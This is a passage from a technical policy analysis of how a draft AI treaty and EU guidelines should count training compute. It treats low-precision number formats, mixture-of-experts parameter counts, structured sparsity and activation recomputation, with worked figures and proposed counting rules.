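| Internal design, Nvidia's data | 64.1 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 63.4 |

MXFP8 is a version of FP8 with a scale factor for every 32 values. None of the formats is consistently ahead. On at least one test, MMLU, changing the dataset had a larger effect than changing the format. The BF16 version of Llama 3 8B scored 46.0 with the public data and 52.7 with Nvidia's, while scores for different formats on the same data stayed within about one point of each other.

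The newest results are in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat. It compared FP4 methods on an 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only about 3 billion parameters on each token. Each was trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. With the best method, the final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16's for the smaller model and less than 0.81% above it for the larger. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 method.

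They also found that short tests can mislead. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. A regulator shouldn't base the weight for a new format on a few small runs.

#### How much a 1% gap in loss is worth

A gap of about 1% looks trivial, but loss falls very slowly as models grow. The formula that *QuEST* adapts comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose constants can convert a gap in loss into a difference in model size:

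loss = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 2.04. A 1.2% higher loss is equivalent to removing about a third of the parameters. For the 12-billion-parameter model, a gap of 1.5% is equivalent to removing about 40%. On this estimate, an operation in these FP4 runs was worth roughly 0.6 to 0.7 of a 16-bit operation, if FP8 and BF16 are about equal.

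The estimate is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their constants to a different kind of model and different data. A loss floor below 1.69 could make the penalty smaller. Nvidia also found that switching to BF16 for the last phase of training reduces the gap, so a developer can avoid part of the penalty with little extra compute. The test scores don't show a penalty as large as losing a third of the parameters would suggest, but they are noisy enough to hide one.

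"Marginal" therefore seems a fair description of the difference between FP8 and 16 bits, but it is less certain for FP4. Even so, the bit-weighted count discounts FP4 operations too much. About 15% of the layers in these runs stayed in 16 bits, so the average bit weight per operation was about 0.36, roughly half of what the operations seem to have been worth.

These comparisons also call for caution because Nvidia, which sells the chips that make FP4 fast, ran or took part in all of them, and because even the largest is below the draft treaty's cap and about 14 times smaller than the EU's threshold of 10^25. Evidence for FP8 extends to larger models. Lemieux and Overton report that DeepSeek trained V3 in FP8 and Meta did the same with Llama 4. But neither developer appears to have published a full-size 16-bit version for comparison, so these runs show that FP8 training works at that scale,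 but not that the resulting models are as good as those trained in 16-bit.

### Runs that mix formats

No large run in these studies used FP4 throughout. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that training diverged, meaning that the loss stopped falling and became unstable, when every matrix used FP4. The last few layers need a wider range and finer steps than FP4 can provide, so Nvidia kept 16% of the layers' matrices in BF16 for its main run. Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, trained with their improved method, also diverged when every layer used FP4. This happened after about 300 billion tokens, so they kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16.

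Nvidia's method also uses longer formats for other parts, including the embedding table, the output projection (the final matrix, which turns the model's internal numbers into predictions) and the attention steps that use no parameters. The master copy of the weights is stored in FP32 because many training adjustments are too small to change a weight stored in a short format.

The bit-weighted count for such a run is a sum over its parts:

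*C* = (*n*₁ × *b*₁ + *n*₂ × *b*₂ + …) / 16

Llama 3 8B shows how much the longer formats matter. Suppose a developer trains it on 1 trillion tokens in passages of 8,192 tokens, with the last 4 of its 32 layers in BF16. The table counts only the half of the attention grid that the causal mask permits.

| Part of the model | Format | Operations | Bit-weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices in the first 28 layers | FP4 | 3.66 × 10^22 | 0.92 × 10^22 |
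| Matrices in the last 4 layers | BF16 | 0.52 × 10^22 | 0.52 × 10^22 |
| Output projection | BF16 | 0.32 × 10^22 | 0.32 × 10^22 |
| Attention steps without parameters | BF16 | 0.64 × 10^22 | 0.64 × 10^22 |
| Total | | 5.1 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

If the developer described the whole run as FP4 and weighted every operation at a quarter, the total would be 1.3 × 10^22, just over half the correct figure. BF16 operations are 29% of the run's operations but 62% of the weighted count.

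Under an equal count, an inspector who calculates operations from the architecture doesn't need to know any of this. Under a bit-weighted count, the developer would have to record

- the size of every matrix multiplication and the format of both its inputs;
- separate entries for the forward pass and the two backward calculations, since each can use a different format;
- the step at which any format changed, such as a switch to BF16 near the end.

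These records would be hard to check against anything else. Parameter and token counts are the same in every format, and the Nvidia post shows that a developer can change the format of a whole run with one setting in the training software. A developer could train in BF16, report FP4 and cut the declared total by more than half.

When records are missing, the cautious assumption about number format depends on the counting rule. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to assume the shortest format if a chip ran work in several formats at once. That suits a count that is based on chip-hours and weights all operations equally, because the shortest format implies the highest speed and so the most operations. In a bit-weighted count based on the model's architecture, the same assumption would give the lowest total, so the default should be the longest format the developer might have used.

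The draft treaty doesn't make clear whether the higher-of-two rule applies to each operation or to the run as a whole, which matters when a run mixes formats. If 20% of a run's operations are in FP32 and 80% are in FP4, and equivalence is based on bit length, every 100 operations are equivalent to 20 × 2 + 80 × 0.25 = 60 FP16 operations. Applied to the whole run, the rule takes the higher of 100 and 60, so the FP32 operations get no extra weight. Applied to each operation, it gives 20 × 2 + 80 × 1 = 120. The draft's wording fits the whole-run reading better, but only the per-operation reading consistently gives extra weight to formats longer than 16 bits.

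Training in FP4 also adds some arithmetic. Before certain backward multiplications, the software multiplies the inputs by small fixed matrices, called Hadamard matrices, which spread out unusually large values so that FP4 can represent them better. If the chips do this as ordinary matrix multiplication, it adds about 0.3% to the operations for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs in Nvidia's 2025 method, and about 3% in the method of Agrusa and colleagues. These steps don't use the model's parameters, so counting operations per use of a parameter leaves them out.

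### What each rule encourages

Counting all operations equally, whatever their format, gives developers near the cap a reason to use longer formats. If they can perform only 10^24 operations, they will want each one to be as useful as possible, and the evidence suggests that a 16-bit operation is somewhat more useful than a 4-bit one. Longer formats also take more chip time. At 40% utilization, 10^24 operations take about 700,000 H100-hours in FP16 and half that in FP8. A large developer could probably afford the extra chip time, so the rule may waste some electricity.

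The best argument for counting operations equally in all formats is that the rule is simple and likely to err on the safe side. Developers can't lower a total calculated from the architecture by misreporting the format. The rule somewhat overstates what an FP4 run can achieve, which is better for a cap than understating it.

A bit-weighted count has the opposite effect, because it allows more operations in formats with fewer bits. Under a cap of 10^24, a developer could perform 2 × 10^24 operations in FP8, or about 2.8 × 10^24 with the mix of formats that Agrusa and colleagues used. At 0.68 of a 16-bit operation each, the operations in that mix would be worth about 1.9 × 10^24 16-bit operations, nearly double the intended limit. The allowance would grow as methods improved. A run that used only 1-bit inputs, which *QuEST* has shown to be stable in its own experiments, could include 1.6 ×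 10^25 operations. BitNet would qualify for such a discount only if the treaty ignored its activations, which use more bits. The rule would give laboratories a strong reason to develop the methods that weaken the cap.

The bit-weighted count is more defensible as a measure of hardware use. On an H100 or a GB200, an hour at full speed produces the same weighted total in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, so an inspector could estimate that total from TPP and chip-hours alone. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the computational workload may differ with precision.

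In practice the match is less exact. The GB200's peak speed is four times as high in FP4 as in BF16, but in the Nvidia post, which used B200 chips from the same generation, training was only 1.59 times as fast in FP4. With the average weight of 0.47 from the Llama 3 8B example, an hour of FP4 training would count as about three quarters of an hour of BF16 training.

The higher-of-two count has the advantages of the equal count and also gives more weight to operations in formats longer than 16 bits. This removes any incentive to move beyond 16 bits for a slightly better model. It also guards against the trick of packing two short multiplications into one long one to report half as many operations. Its weakness is that its wording relies heavily on an undefined term.

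A treaty could keep the benefit and avoid the ambiguity by counting each operation as max(1, *b* / 16), where *b* is the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, excluding scale factors. An operation in FP4, FP8 or FP16 would then count as one, and an operation in FP32 as two. Developers would need to keep records of number formats only for operations above 16 bits, and TPP would still be used to limit hardware.

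## Counting mixture-of-experts models and structured sparsity

The formula 6 × *P* × *D* assumes that a model uses every parameter on every token, but many of the largest recent models don't. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, and may use as little as 5% of its parameters on any one token. If *P* means total parameters, the count can be 20 times higher than if it means active parameters, a far bigger difference than any choice of number format makes.

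### How routing works

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. According to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, it sends each token through 4 of 128 experts, plus a shared expert that every token uses. An expert is a small group of ordinary layers, like the pair that expands a list of 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and shrinks it back. In a typical design, each mixture-of-experts layer handles a token in four steps:

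1. A small matrix called the router, with one row of parameters per expert, multiplies the token's list of numbers and produces 128 scores.
2. The software keeps the four highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to 1.
3. It sends the token's list to those four experts, which may sit on different chips, and to the shared expert.
4. Each expert calculates its output. The software multiplies the four outputs by their weights and adds them up, together with the shared expert's output.

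In the backward pass, the error signal returns only through the experts that the token used. The other 124 require no operations for that token in the forward or backward pass. But the next token may go to different experts, so parameters that are "inactive" for one token still get trained over a whole run.

Four of 128 experts is about 3%, but the active share of the whole model is higher because every token also uses the attention matrices and the shared expert. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. If its experts are all the same size, the 128 experts contain about 1,033 billion parameters, and each token uses 32 billion of those plus all of the remaining 17 billion.

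### Active and total parameters

The table applies both versions of the formula to three of Mistral AI's open-weight models. The figures for Large 4 come from the company's preview page, *Mistral Large 4* (6 October 2026), and those for Large 3 come from its *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). Mistral AI gives 119 billion total and 6 billion active parameters for Small 4. The company doesn't appear to have published token counts, so the table assumes 15 trillion tokens for each model, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

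| Model | Total | Active | Ratio | 6 × active × tokens | 6 × total × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 (October 2026) | 1,050 billion | 49 billion | 21 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Small 4 (March 2026) | 119 billion | 6 billion | 20 | 5.4 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | 16 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^25 |

On these assumptions, Small 4 would be within the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations if only active parameters were counted, but above even the EU's threshold of 10^25 if all parameters were. The ratio of total to active parameters varies more among other developers' models. It is about 10 for the 30-billion-parameter model in the FP4 experiments, 18 for DeepSeek-V3 and 32 for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025.

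The choice between counting total and active parameters also matters for Large 4's legal position. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that the company's documents don't make clear how the model is classified under the AI Act. The model would have passed 10^25 operations after 1.6 trillion tokens by the total count, which is very little data for a model of this size, but would need 34 trillion by the active count.

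Only the active-parameter count is close to the number of operations the chips performed. Maier reports that Mistral AI trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. At a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilization, those GPUs would take about two weeks to perform the 4.4 × 10^24 operations in the table, and more than nine months to perform 9.5 × 10^25.

Published counts of active parameters also differ. The preview page gives 49 billion for Large 4, but Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), dated 5 November, gives 52 billion. Maier explains that the higher figure includes the embedding and output layers. Of these two, only the output layer involves multiplication, so the best figure probably lies between 49 and 52 billion. The difference between the published figures is 6%, more than the 5% that the Frontier Model Forum allows for all approximations together.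 The figures for Small 4 differ similarly, with 6 billion in the announcement and 6.5 billion in Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*.

In some models, the number of active parameters varies from token to token. Meituan's LongCat-Flash, a 2025 model with 560 billion parameters, uses an average of about 27 billion per token, but the number ranges from 18.6 to 31.3 billion depending on how much work the router assigns to the token. A developer who multiplied the lowest figure by the number of tokens would understate the run's compute by almost a third. A treaty should require developers to use the average over all training tokens.

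### What existing rules say

Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters, and Epoch AI does the same for its database. The European Commission's guidelines indirectly lead to the same approach. Their simplified formula, 6 × *P* × *D*, uses total parameters, but the guidelines offer it only for "some dense" language models, those that use all their parameters on every token. A developer of a mixture-of-experts model must use the general method, which multiplies the number of full passes by the operations in each. Unused experts perform no operations, so the total includes only operations from active parameters.

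A hurried reader could easily miss this, because the shortcut is the only formula in the guidelines that mentions parameters, and every architecture-based example uses it. If Mistral AI mistakenly applied it to Large 4, the company would overstate its total by a factor of about 21. A treaty should say explicitly how to count sparse models, because they are no longer an exception.

### Do the unused parameters add capability?

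An active count treats a model with 49 billion parameters the same as one with 1.05 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion at a time. Erben and colleagues write that sparsity reduces computation "while maintaining model capabilities". If that is right, then under a cap based on the active count, a sparse model can match a dense one while using up less of its allowance.

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters to measure how much compute a mixture-of-experts model saves over a dense model of equal performance. The saving grew as the share of active experts fell and as the size of the run increased. They tested this by training one model of each type on the same 1 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model, with 0.85 billion active parameters, matched the dense model, with 6.1 billion, using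 less than a seventh of the compute.

Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) compares sparse models that each have 8 active experts but differ in their total number of experts. The loss kept falling as the total increased, even though the operations per token stayed the same. To reach the same loss, a model with 384 experts needed 1.69 times less compute than one with 64, 1.39 times less than one with 128, and 1.15 times less than one with 256.

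In these three figures, the saving grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of experts. Doubling the experts is then worth about 23% more compute, and matching the benefit of doubled compute takes about ten times as many experts. Ten times as many experts would give a model like Mistral Large 4 roughly 10 trillion parameters, which at 8 bits per parameter would fill the memory of about 125 H100s, before counting anything else that training has to store. The active count does therefore leave a loophole, but each further gain of the same size requires adding more experts than the last.

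Lower loss may also somewhat overstate the benefit of sparsity. Abnar, Shah and colleagues found in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) that sparser models reached a lower loss for the same training compute. But dense models did better on reading comprehension than sparse models with the same loss, so for some abilities, extra stored parameters don't seem to make up for fewer operations per token.

A total count would err much further in the other direction. In the Kimi K2 comparison, using six times as many experts gave the same benefit as 1.69 times as much compute, but the total count would rise almost sixfold. Under a 10^24 cap, a developer could train Mistral Large 4 on only 160 billion tokens by the total count, compared with 3.4 trillion by the active count. A total count would in effect ban large sparse models and push developers towards dense ones, which need more chips and electricity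 for the same result.

A drafter could try to correct the active count with a multiplier that depends on sparsity, but the multiplier would be hard to choose. The Ant Group result implies a factor of seven relative to a dense model, but the Ant Group researchers found that the saving changes with scale, and the Kimi K2 figures compare only sparse models. Both groups build and promote sparse models, and neither tested its pattern on runs near 10^25.

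It seems better to keep the active count and choose the cap with sparse models in mind. If drafters set the cap at 10^24 operations based on what dense models can do with that much compute, a sparse model might reach the same capability with 1.4 × 10^23, according to the Ant Group figure. Requiring developers to report total parameters as well would let a regulator notice if the ratio of total to active parameters started to rise.

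### Operations spent on routing and padding

Routing takes very little arithmetic. A router has one row per expert, so a model with a width of 8,000, 128 experts and 60 layers would have about 61 million router parameters, or about 0.1% of Mistral Large 4's active parameters. The Frontier Model Forum lets developers leave routers out of the count, within its overall 5% allowance. A developer who counts active parameters from the model's files will probably include them anyway, since every token uses them. Moving tokens between chips takes a lot of time but almost no arithmetic, so it lowers utilization without raising the count.

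Padding can be much larger. Tokens don't spread evenly over the experts, yet chips work most efficiently on blocks of a fixed size. One common solution, which Google researchers used in the *Switch Transformers* paper (2021), gives each expert a fixed number of places:

places per expert = tokens in the batch × experts per token / number of experts × capacity factor

Suppose a batch has 8,192 tokens and each token goes to 4 of 128 experts. Each expert receives 256 tokens on average and, with a capacity factor of 1.25, has 320 places. If only 200 tokens arrive, the software fills the other 120 places with zeros, and the chip still multiplies those zeros by the expert's parameters. If 350 arrive, the last 30 skip the expert.

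The chips therefore do 25% more expert arithmetic than the average load requires, however the tokens are distributed among the experts. For Mistral Large 4, where the routed experts account for about 32 of the 49 billion active parameters, a capacity factor of 1.25 would raise the operations executed by about 16%. (This is an illustration, not a report of how Mistral AI trained the model.) Skipped tokens cause a small error in the opposite direction, because the count based on active parameters includes operations that the chips never performed for those tokens.

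Newer software can avoid most of this waste. *MegaBlocks* (Gale and colleagues, 2022) divides the work into small blocks, so each expert can process as many tokens as arrive and only the last block needs padding. With blocks of 128 tokens, an expert wastes about 64 places on average, equal to a quarter of the tokens if 256 arrive but under 1% if 8,000 do.

None of the existing texts has a rule for padding. The Commission's general method refers to the operations "performed" in a full pass, which would include multiplications of zeros. But its broader principle covers compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and padding contributes nothing. If the treaty counts an operation each time the model applies a parameter to an input, padding isn't counted, because the zeros don't come from any token. That seems better, since otherwise two identical models could have different totals because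 they were trained with different software.

The hardware-based method counts padding unless someone subtracts it. Erben and colleagues write that the method accounts for mixture-of-experts models "naturally", which is true only of the unused experts. Their annex recommends adjusting the utilization rate to reflect actual compute usage. An inspector would need the capacity factor and the share of skipped tokens to do that, so developers should record both.

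### Frozen parameters and a second meaning of "active"

The annex by Erben and colleagues also has a formula for runs in which the developer freezes some parameters:

*C* = (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × *D*

This formula makes sense only if "active" means "being trained", since every parameter takes 4 operations per token and those being trained take 2 more. If no parameters are frozen, the two quantities are equal and the formula correctly gives 6 × *P* × *D*.

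But the sentence just before it uses "active" for the parameters that a mixture-of-experts model uses in each forward pass. Putting Mistral Large 4's published figures into the formula would give 4.3 trillion operations per token, almost 15 times the correct figure of 0.29 trillion for training the whole model. Conversely, a developer who trains only 1 billion parameters of a dense 70-billion-parameter model could call those the active parameters, use 6 × active × tokens, and report 6 billion operations per token instead of 282 billion.

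A treaty should use two separate terms. If *U* is the number of parameters that a token uses, and *R* is the number of those that training also adjusts, then

*C* = (4 × *U* + 2 × *R*) × *D*

For example, if a developer fine-tunes Mistral Large 4 with all its routed experts frozen, each token still uses 49 billion parameters, but training adjusts only about 17 billion of them. The run takes about 230 billion operations per token, 22% less than full training.

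Even this version overstates the count when the frozen parameters are all at the bottom of the model. The backward pass can then stop at the lowest layer still being trained, and the layers below it take only 2 operations per parameter. This often happens when a developer attaches an existing image encoder (a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers) to a language model. Mistral Large 4 has an image encoder with 1.6 billion parameters. If Mistral AI kept it frozen, each piece of an image would take 3.2 billion operations in the encoder instead of 9.6 billion. Text tokens don't pass through the encoder, so its parameters belong in the count only for images.

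### Building a model from separately trained experts

A developer can train several models separately and use them as the starting point for a mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues consider ten such models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, and recommend counting the combined model at the largest single total, 10^25, rather than the sum, 10^26. They recommend this because such a model mostly draws on existing capabilities and because they have no evidence of developers exploiting the rule. They acknowledge that developers could use it to hide compute and say regulators may need to reconsider.

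The risk seems too large for a cap. A developer could train ten models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, all legal under the draft treaty, and combine them into one that also counts as 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The true total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, plus the compute used to train them to work together.

The other texts add up the totals. The Commission includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer integrates into a new model. If a developer combines models and then trains them further, the Forum treats them as a single model "with all the resulting computation". Epoch AI includes pretrained models used as components. Erben and colleagues also recommend adding up the parts when a developer merges models into one set of weights, counting any shared starting point only once.

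That last rule would also work for experts. If a developer used 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train one base model, made ten copies and used another 10^23 to specialise each, the total would be 1.5 × 10^24, above the draft's cap. Taking the largest total for any one copy would give 6 × 10^23, because it leaves out the other nine specialisations.

### 2:4 structured sparsity

Structured sparsity works inside a single matrix. In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores only the other two, each with a 2-bit label giving its position in the group. When it multiplies the matrix by a list of inputs, it uses the labels to pick the two inputs it needs from each group of four. It therefore does half the multiplications and, at best, finishes in half the time.

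Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with a footnote explaining that this figure is for sparse matrices and is half as high without sparsity. On a sparse matrix, the chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second, and the datasheet figure also counts the operations the chip skips. A chip that couldn't skip operations would need to run at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s to process the same matrix in the same time.

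This creates a problem for the JRC study's advice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on non-zero parameters. For the hardware-based method, they say the developer "needs to substitute the according peak FLOP performance", which seems to mean the sparse peak. But the sparse peak includes the skipped multiplications, which the non-zero rule excludes.

A model the size of the Commission's Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trains on 3.3 trillion tokens. If half its weights were zero and the chips skipped every multiplication by zero, the run would need 3.8 × 10^22 operations, which would take about 26,400 chip-hours on H100s sustaining 40% of their peak.

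| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Architecture-based, non-zero parameters only | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Hardware-based, ordinary peak (989 trillion) | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Hardware-based, sparse peak (1,979 trillion) | 7.5 × 10^22 |

The sparse peak gives the right answer only if the developer also calculates utilization from that peak, which halves the figure to 20%. It is simpler to use the ordinary peak, as the definition of TPP does.

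#### Skipping zeros during training

In practice, training can't skip half of everything. Each training step has three matrix multiplications, and the pattern helps with them to different degrees:

- The forward pass uses the sparse weights directly, so the chip can skip half the work.
- To pass the error signal down, the chip uses the same matrix turned on its side. Two zeros in every four along the rows don't guarantee two in every four down the columns, so the chip can skip half the work only if the developer has chosen a pattern that holds in both directions.
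- Calculating the effect of each parameter on the error doesn't involve the weights, so zeros in them don't speed it up. Many methods also need this result for the zeroed weights, to decide whether some of them should return.

The total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 operations per weight position, zeros included, or 5 if the pattern holds in only one direction. The JRC formula gives 3 when *N* includes only the non-zero parameters. For the model above, the actual count would be 5.0 × 10^22 or 6.3 × 10^22, compared with 3.8 × 10^22 from the formula. If an inspector applied the sparse peak to the whole run in the four-operation case, the result would be 1.0 × 10^23, more than the 7.5 × 10^22 for a dense model of the same size.

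Nvidia designed the pattern mainly for running finished models. In *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Mishra and colleagues at Nvidia first train a dense network, then set half the weights to zero and train again to recover the lost accuracy. The first phase is ordinary training, so it should count in full even though the finished model is sparse.

#### Which zeros should count

"Non-zero parameters" is also too loose as a legal definition. Short number formats produce many zeros because small values round to zero. The later version of BitNet, with weights of −1, 0 and +1, rounds a weight to zero when its size is less than half the average. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 31% of them round to zero. Read literally, the JRC rule would let the developer leave those operations out of the count, although the chips may well perform them and the zeros carry information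 learned in training.

A treaty could avoid the problem by counting every position in each matrix that a token passes through, including the zeros. This would overstate the operations in a 2:4 run by at most a factor of two, and inspectors would not have to examine individual weights. The rule would count zeros inside a matrix but not unused experts, for a practical reason. The number of experts per token is a fixed and visible part of the design, while the zeros can change at every step.

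#### Stating the peak

Whichever rule a treaty adopts for counting operations on zeros, it should also specify which peak performance figure to use. The Commission's formula refers only to "peak theoretical performance". Its example for Model H, a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, uses the ordinary peak of 989 trillion operations per second and gives a total of 6.5 × 10^23 operations. A developer or inspector who used the datasheet's peak with sparsity, 1,979 trillion, would get 1.3 × 10^24, and a legal run would be counted as prohibited under the draft treaty.

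On newer chips, halving the advertised speed with sparsity may not give the correct speed without it. For a server with eight Blackwell Ultra chips, Nvidia lists an FP4 speed of 144 × 10^15 FLOP/s with sparsity and 108 × 10^15 without. Halving the first figure would give 72 × 10^15, which is a third too low. The treaty should require the manufacturer's non-sparse figure for each number format.

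## Recomputed and wasted operations

A chip that skips zeros performs fewer operations than the model's size suggests. But in many training runs, the chips do some of the work twice, which adds operations. Most of this repetition comes from activation recomputation, a way of saving memory. The rest comes from hardware failures, after which the developer has to rerun part of the training.

### Activation recomputation

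The backward pass reuses the activations from the forward pass, including each layer's inputs. It runs from the top layer to the bottom, so the chips normally have to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer.

This takes a lot of memory. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, estimate that one layer has to store about *T* × *w* × (34 + 5 × *a* × *T* / *w*) bytes for a passage of *T* tokens, where *w* is the model's width and *a* its number of attention heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers, 96 heads and a width of 12,288, so a single passage of 2,048 tokens needs 2.9 GB per layer, or 275 GB in all. The Nvidia A100s in their experiments had 80 GB each, and the parameters had to fit in memory too.

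With full activation recomputation, the chips keep only the input to each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, they run its forward pass again from the saved input, use the recovered activations, and discard them. The operations per parameter per token are then:

- forward pass: 2
- second forward pass: 2
- backward pass: 4

The total is 8 instead of 6, or a third more. The ratio is the same for attention.

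Korthikanti and colleagues at Nvidia proposed selective recomputation, which repeats only part of each layer. The attention steps that use no parameters account for 70% of GPT-3's stored activations but need little arithmetic, so the chips discard only those activations and recompute them.

| Method | GPT-3 activations stored per passage | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|
| No recomputation | 275 GB | none |
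| Selective recomputation | 82 GB | 2.7% |
| Full recomputation | 5 GB | 33% |

The published figure of 2.7% may be about three times too high. It matches what these attention steps add in the forward and backward passes together, *T* / (6 × *w*), but selective recomputation repeats only the forward part, which would add about 0.9%. Either figure is negligible for GPT-3, but the overhead grows with passage length. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, trained only on passages of 131,072 tokens, repeating these steps would add about 19% if the software calculates the whole attention grid.

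The extra time doesn't exactly match the extra operations. For one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, Korthikanti and colleagues measured 39% more time with full recomputation and 7% more with selective recomputation.

Newer chips have more memory, so some developers can avoid activation recomputation for much of their training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s, needed no recomputation. But the company used full recomputation in a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts long tasks and training reinforces successful attempts. One project can therefore need a coefficient of 6 in one stage and 8 in another.

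Even a run with recomputation switched off may repeat some work. Reflection AI used FlashAttention-4, one of a family of attention programs designed to recalculate the attention scores in the backward pass. This adds about a sixth to the attention work. Attention was about 2% of the operations in Reflection AI's main run, so the recalculation added around 0.3% to the total.

### Two measures of utilization

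Engineers have two ways to state how much of a chip's peak throughput a run achieved:

- Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the operations that the model requires per second, divided by peak throughput. It leaves out recomputation.
- Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is the operations that the chips execute per second, divided by the same peak. It includes recomputation.

The definitions of MFU and HFU come from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model. The two measures are close with selective recomputation. Korthikanti and colleagues, who adopted the definitions, report an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0% for a model with 1 trillion parameters.

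The gap between HFU and MFU is much wider with full recomputation than with selective recomputation. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s with each method and published the MFU. The HFU figures below are estimates, based on an HFU-to-MFU ratio of 8 to 6 for full recomputation and on the gap they measured on a smaller cluster for selective recomputation.

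| Method | MFU | HFU (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 42.1% | about 56% |
| Selective recomputation | 54.2% | about 55% |

The chips worked about equally hard in both cases, but with full recomputation a quarter of their work was repetition.

The hardware-based method's result includes recomputation if the utilization factor, *U*, is hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), but not if it is model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The European Commission asks only for "GPU utilisation", which could mean either. Erben and colleagues use MFU but write that the hardware-based method captures all computation, which is true only with HFU.

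Developers usually calculate MFU from the architecture, which is another drawback for an inspector. Reflection AI, for example, counts 6 operations per active parameter per token. Multiplying such an MFU by the chip time and peak throughput returns the architecture-based total, so the result isn't an independent check on the number of parameters or tokens.

### Should repeated work count?

The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving recomputation out of the count. It argues that the extra operations save memory without making the model more capable, because they only replace information that the chips could have calculated once and stored. The second forward pass does use the same inputs and parameters as the first, and it produces the same activations apart from rounding.

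The European Commission lists "recomputation of activations to save memory" among the compute that "need not be included". Developers may still count it, so two developers could report totals a third apart for the same run and both follow the guidelines.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would instead count all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, whether or not it was needed in theory. Their main reason is that developers can exploit narrow rules. They argue that excluding recomputation and discarded branches, among other things, would let developers hide substantial parts of the development process.

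The best example from Casper and colleagues, however, concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs helped to train V3. Unlike the omitted training, recomputation does not make the model better, and they give no separate argument for counting it.

A more practical reason to count recomputation is that a hardware record can't separate it from other operations. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against excluding specific techniques from the definition of training compute, although their own architecture-based formula leaves recomputation out.

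Whether recomputed operations count could decide whether a run is legal. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23 operations without recomputation, which is within the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. With full recomputation, the chips perform 1.12 × 10^24 operations to produce the same model, which exceeds the cap.

Published totals follow no single convention, so a treaty can't rely on common practice to settle whether recomputed and wasted operations count. *Asymmetric Looped Transformers* (2026) includes recomputation in the operations it reports per training step, measured on H100s. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), a study of models trained on brain images, reports 9.4 × 10^22 operations for training, excluding superseded training attempts.

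Excluding recomputation seems the better rule for a cap meant to limit capability, but the developer should have to show how many operations were recomputed.

#### Developers with less memory

Counting recomputation would also treat developers unequally. A developer whose chips have enough memory could use the full 10^24 operations for training. One who needed full recomputation would reach the cap after 7.5 × 10^23 operations of actual training, and would have to use a smaller model or a quarter less data.

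Memory limits can make recomputation unavoidable. *ScaleRLT* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning test on a single Nvidia GH200, where each sequence added about 12 GiB of activations. The chip could process three sequences at once without recomputation but ran out of memory at four. With recomputation, it could process 32.

A developer with small chips can instead process fewer sequences at a time, use selective recomputation, or spread the model over more chips, though spreading it requires more communication between them. The penalty would therefore often be well below a third. It would still fall mainly on developers with older or cheaper hardware. Under an international treaty, that could include whole countries that can't buy the newest chips, and they would have a reason to object to a rule that gave others a larger allowance for the same model.

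### Subtracting recomputation from a hardware record

An architecture-based count leaves out recomputation automatically, but an inspector who works from a hardware record has to subtract it. If a fraction *f* of the layers used full recomputation, then approximately

required operations = executed operations × 6 / (6 + 2 × *f*)

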